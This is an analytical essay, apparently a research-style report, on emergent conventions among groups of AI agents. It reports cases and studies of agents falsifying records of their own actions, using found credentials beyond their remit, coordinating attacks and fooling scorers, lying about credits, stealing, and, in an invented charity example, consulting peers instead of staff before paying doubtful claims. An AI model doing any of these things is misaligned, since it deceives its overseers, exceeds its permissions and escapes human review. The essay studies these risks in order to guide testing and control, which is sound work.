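This premise is false. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high cost customers money, though nobody supposes that the prices mean anything to the algorithms. In *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli (2026) makes the same point about the attack on Hugging Face: "This was not an awakening. It was coordination." On this account, the agents needed an objective, the skills to pursue it, weaknesses to exploit and a way to share what they found. They didn't need to be conscious, just as ants don't need to understand a problem for their colony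 to solve it.

A weaker premise is more plausible. People sometimes defend a custom even when doing so harms them greatly, because it matters to them. If nothing matters to agents, they lack one reason to resist change. But groups of agents can still resist changing something that can hardly mean much to them, such as a letter. In the naming game, most of a Llama 2 population had to push for the other letter before the rest abandoned the stronger one.

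A culture among agents is also not necessarily dangerous. The six agents that write "harbour" on finished spreadsheets have a culture in the broad sense, and it does no harm. The risk depends on what a convention leads agents to do and on how easily people can notice and change it.

### Five properties that matter under any name

Five properties make a convention more important for safety. None of them requires agents to be alive.

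| Property | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It changes what agents do | Agents that follow it act differently from otherwise identical agents that do not |
| It spreads to newcomers | New agents adopt it after reading others' messages or files, while copies without access to these do not |
| It outlasts individual runs | Agents still follow it after all those that started it have stopped |
| It does not appear when one agent is tested alone | Groups develop it, but lone copies with the same prompt and tools do not |
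| People struggle to read it | Outsiders who read the agents' messages wrongly predict what the agents will do next |

In experiments, agents have changed their choices to match one another's, but the choices were mostly between harmless words. The evidence that conventions change more serious conduct comes from single cases. For example, agents on OpenAI's message board had introduced a convention called HOLD to stop one another from interfering with shared work. One agent there found login details for a cloud computing service. According to Wijk and colleagues, it reasoned that it was free to see what the details gave access to, because no HOLD applied and the board did not forbid using them outside Hugging Face. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun the agent without the convention to see if it would have done the same.

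The evidence that practices spread to newcomers is stronger. Within three hours of the board's first message, 53 agents had posted on it. Techniques for falsifying records also spread on the board. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify the record of their own actions, but few others adopted them. Another agent then published a ready-to-use method, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified something. Wijk and colleagues suggest that more agents may have adopted this method because it was easy to use, though they are unsure of the exact timing.

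There is less evidence that conventions outlast the agents that started them. After the study period, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages as the first set had. This case is promising, but the study did not examine it.

A practice can also return without anyone passing it on. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software that hosted an earlier board, which erased the messages, and it restarted its experiments the next day. By 8 July agents were leaving messages for one another again. Baronchelli describes this as agents rebuilding a channel after people removed it. But the agent that started the main board seems to have worked out the idea for itself over several hours, so this looks more like reinvention. Deleting the messages removed any conventions they contained, but the model still tended to seek contact with other agents.

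It is often unknown whether a practice would have appeared in a lone agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of tests for agents, notes that some risks, such as collusion and cascading errors, are "entirely absent when agents operate individually". The biases that emerged in the naming game are experimental evidence for this. In OpenAI's incident, only a small share of the agents launched used the board, which allows a rougher comparison with the rest. But the agents that found the board had usually received impossible tasks, which gave them more reason to cheat. A fair test would give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without a board.

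Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days and still found the board's messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. They could sort about 93% of entries by type with simple text patterns, but a reader who knows that a message is a question still has to work out what the question is. One report that a login had stopped working ended with "laneDead_noMutation". The agents had little space for each message and used many technical abbreviations. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, so the board's obscurity is poor evidence of secrecy.

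### The case for testing groups

Before the incident, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. They describe three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), or agents may cooperate when people need them to compete or check one another (collusion). Shared rules can prevent miscoordination, so Hammond and colleagues recommend research on norms and conventions, but the same rules could also make collusion easier.

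They argue that aligning each agent with the values and preferences of whoever it works for is not enough. Agents that faithfully serve rival companies may still come into damaging conflict. Combining models can also defeat safeguards that work on each model separately. In an experiment they describe, two models, one more skilled and the other with weaker safeguards, each produced a certain kind of insecure code in less than 3% of attempts when working alone, but succeeded 43% of the time when someone split the work between them. Because a person designed this combination, the result supports testing models together but is only weak evidence about conventions.

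Hammond and colleagues also offer a way to discuss a group's goals without settling whether anything matters to its members. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they ascribe a goal to a system only when this helps predict what it does. A single termite may have no goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour well. In the same sense, a safety team can say that the agents on OpenAI's board aimed to fool the scorer.

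In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced agents had shown this kind of agency as a group. The board is a possible case, but a weak one if the goal was to fool the scorer, because many individual agents already had that goal. The group's willingness to use up some members' chances in order to inform the rest is a better candidate.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, propose a framework for such research. They borrow it from a debate in psychology about whether behaviour comes mainly from the person or from the situation. For an agent, the "person" is what the model learned in training, and the "situation" includes its prompt and the other agents. They write the state of agent *i* at the next step as

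*h*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ(*t* + 1), *d*ᵢ(*t* + 1))

Here *e*ᵢ is what the agent observes in its environment, *d*ᵢ is what it receives from other agents, and *f*ᵢ is how it responds to both. What it receives depends on the states of all the agents one step earlier. A test of a lone agent leaves *d*ᵢ empty. The tester can fill it with invented messages, which is easy and often useful, but then no other agent reacts to the tested agent's replies.

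Ferrarotti and colleagues also point out that ordinary experimental designs can fail when agents influence one another. Suppose a safety team warns half the agents on a board not to take orders from peers. If those agents repeat the warning to the other half, the team can no longer see how agents behave without it. One solution is to warn every agent in some groups and none in others.

They also suggest looking for shared norms by measuring mutual information, or how well one agent's output predicts another's. Shared training alone could produce a high score, so the measure would need a comparison with agents that had no contact with each other.

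### Agents among other developers' models

Emergence AI, the company whose agents coined "cold hands", has studied how agents behave alongside other companies' models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five simulated worlds, each with ten agents and due to run for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. The table shows the share of agents' actions that broke these rules.

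| Model | Among copies of itself | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |

Emergence AI's public account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, says that Claude agents were peaceful in isolation but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. Euronews (2026) also reported that they contributed to crime there despite being peaceful in their own society. But the increase consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, two of them thefts, all by one of the two Claude agents. That agent may have learned theft from its neighbours, but it may also have been retaliating or short of credits. The Claude agents had also not been isolated before, since each had shared a world with nine other Claude agents.

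The figures for deception even suggest the opposite. In the Claude world, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which agents lied about their resources, typically by claiming to have no credits left. In the mixed world they confirmed 12 deceptions of various kinds, none by Claude agents. If the two Claude agents there had lied as often as those in the Claude world, we would expect three or four cases.

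The fall in violations among Grok agents is much larger. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them, but the Grok agents may have had fewer attacks to answer. The paper also mentions restraint as one possible reason why violations in the mixed world levelled off. Emergence AI's public account suggests a simpler reason: seven of the ten agents had died. The figures come from one run of each world. Other runs showed the same broad patterns, but Akkil and colleagues do not claim to have established what caused them.

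In the magazine Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. The logs could provide better evidence for the claim about crime. A researcher could compare what agents do in the hour after a theft with what they do at other times. If victims then steal from third parties more often than usual, theft may be spreading, but if they steal only from the thief, they are probably retaliating. Whether crime spreads matters in practice because, as another Emergence researcher told the magazine, one business may use agents from several suppliers, some less thoroughly tested than others.

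### Whether isolation and permissions would be enough

A sceptic may agree that groups can be dangerous but see no need to study their norms. OpenAI's agents could form a group only because they could all write to the same software. If the company had properly separated them, there would have been no board and no joint attack. Similarly, no agent in Emergence's worlds could have committed arson without the tool for it. Akkil and colleagues themselves recommend software that checks each action before it happens. Such a check can block an action whatever the agent believes, while a rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it.

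Controls can limit the behaviour of a whole group without anyone understanding its customs. Hammond and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges that automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply.

This is a good reason to put isolation and permissions first. The agents in OpenAI's incident used several channels besides the main board, so their isolation was badly incomplete, and the incident does not show that better isolation would have failed.

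The sceptic's case is weaker when agents have to communicate to do their work. Hammond and colleagues cite a view that developers can easily prevent collusion by restricting agents' channels, training data and objectives, but point out that few researchers have tested this. Permissions also block only the actions that somebody thought to restrict. Agents in the Claude world lied about their credits in ordinary messages, and they needed to send messages for legitimate purposes. Showing everyone's balance might have stopped the lies, but the designers would first have had to know about the problem. Studying what agents do together can therefore help a developer choose the right permissions.

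### Where the objection affects practice

The living-creatures objection is more useful as a warning about how to interpret what agents write. In Emergence's mixed world, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". If nothing matters to agents, the vote was not an act of despair, even though it reads like one.

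A safety team may not be able to settle what such a text expresses, but it should not base a remedy on a motive it has only assumed. OpenAI's agents often wrote about helping their peers, and one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training caused the behaviour, changing it would be a more direct remedy than assuming the agents were loyal to each other and trying to make them loyal to people instead. Comparing models with and without the training would give better evidence of the cause than anything the agents wrote about altruism.

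The comparison with human culture can also mislead people about how long a practice will last. An operator can delete a message board and every memory file in a day, which nobody can do to a town's memory. Ferrarotti and colleagues also expect that behaviour which emerged in one context may disappear when an agent leaves it. In *The Mores of Machines*, Dias (2026) nevertheless draws on Tocqueville's account of how America's founders shaped its later habits and laws to conclude that people must cultivate good habits in agents now because they cannot redesign them later.

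Dias's argument is stronger for values that a model acquires in training, because deleting its notes does not remove them. Before relying on deletion, a team should start a fresh copy of the group and check whether the practice comes back. Whether the agents are alive matters less here than whether the practice is stored in their notes or in the model.

The objection also affects what researchers owe the agents they study. Ethnographers try to protect their informants from harm. If nothing can matter to agents, researchers can deceive or repeatedly restart them without wronging them, though they must still consider any people involved. Someone who doubts the objection could reasonably avoid tests that would reveal little and would be cruel if the agents had interests.

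But even if agents have no interests, researchers should not trust their answers more, because an informant can give slanted answers with nothing to gain. Wijk and colleagues, for example, worried that reading about agents that colluded might make their AI readers more inclined to collude.

Talk of culture can also draw attention away from the company that built and ran the agents. Saying that "the agents developed a culture of cheating" leaves out who set their tasks. An estimated 30–40% of the targets in OpenAI's test were impossible to attack in the intended way, and OpenAI gave the agents access to the same software. Emergence AI made resources scarce in its worlds and supplied the tools for crime. The agents' conventions may help explain what happened next, but did not create these conditions.

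The law may not assign responsibility clearly either. Hammond and colleagues note that developers and users may not be liable for harm they did not intend and could not reasonably have expected. Published studies of agents' conventions could make it harder for a company to call a well-documented pattern unexpected. If several companies' agents contribute to the same harm, a court must also decide how to divide responsibility. One existing approach, joint and several liability, lets the injured party recover the full amount from any of those responsible. Baronchelli insists that accountability must not "disappear into the gaps" between models, tools and operators. The word "culture" need not obscure accountability, since people often blame managers for a bad culture at their company.

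### A team that stops asking people

The wording of a finding can matter a lot. In an invented example, a charity uses twelve agents to check and pay grant claims. Their instructions say to ask a member of staff if they are unsure about a claim. Staff usually answer in three hours, while other agents answer in a minute.

In the first week, the agents send 40 of their 50 questions to staff. By the sixth week, they send 5 of 50 to staff and ask one another the rest in a shared channel that they call "the table". Nine of their memory files contain the line "check with the table first". Two agents that join in the fourth week start by asking staff, but switch after reading the channel. When an agent takes a question to staff in the fifth week, another complains that the table had already settled it. Agents begin to pay doubtful claims and attach the note "table is fine with it".

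Wijk and colleagues similarly found that some agents on OpenAI's board raised security concerns with the board instead of with people. One saw a private key in some logs and asked the board for urgent containment. Other agents saw no easy way to reach a human, whereas the charity's agents have an easy way and stop using it.

An observer might describe the charity's agents in the language of culture:

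> The agents have developed a culture of mutual trust. They gather at a table where every member has a place, and they regard staff as outsiders. Newcomers soon learn to belong. Once the table has accepted a claim, nobody questions it.

Another observer might describe a convention:

> The share of agents' questions that went to staff fell from 80% to 10% in six weeks. Nine of twelve memory files contain an instruction to ask other agents first. Both newcomers adopted the practice after reading the channel, and one agent objected when another took a question to staff.

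The first description would probably lead a safety team to work on the agents' attitudes, perhaps by telling them in their prompts to trust staff or by asking them why they feel closer to one another. A manager who believes that machines cannot have culture might ignore the finding. But nothing in the record shows that the agents regard staff as outsiders, and the three-hour wait could explain why they stopped asking staff.

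The second description makes it easier to see what to test. The team can copy the group and have staff answer the copies within a minute. If the copies go back to asking staff, the delay probably kept the practice going. If they don't, the team can delete the advice from the copies' memory files and clear the channel's history. If the practice then returns, the model itself may tend to ask peers, and the charity may need a different model. The charity has a problem whether or not the practice is strictly a convention, but the team can test for that by having eleven agents in another copy refer every question to staff and seeing what the twelfth does.

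However, only the first description includes the important point that agents have begun to treat the table's opinion as approval. Suppose the charity responds to the falling number of questions by requiring staff to approve every claim that an agent marks as doubtful. An agent that the table has reassured will no longer mark its claim as doubtful, so the rule will miss the claims that staff most need to see. The charity would do better to require staff approval for every claim above a certain amount and check a random sample of the rest.
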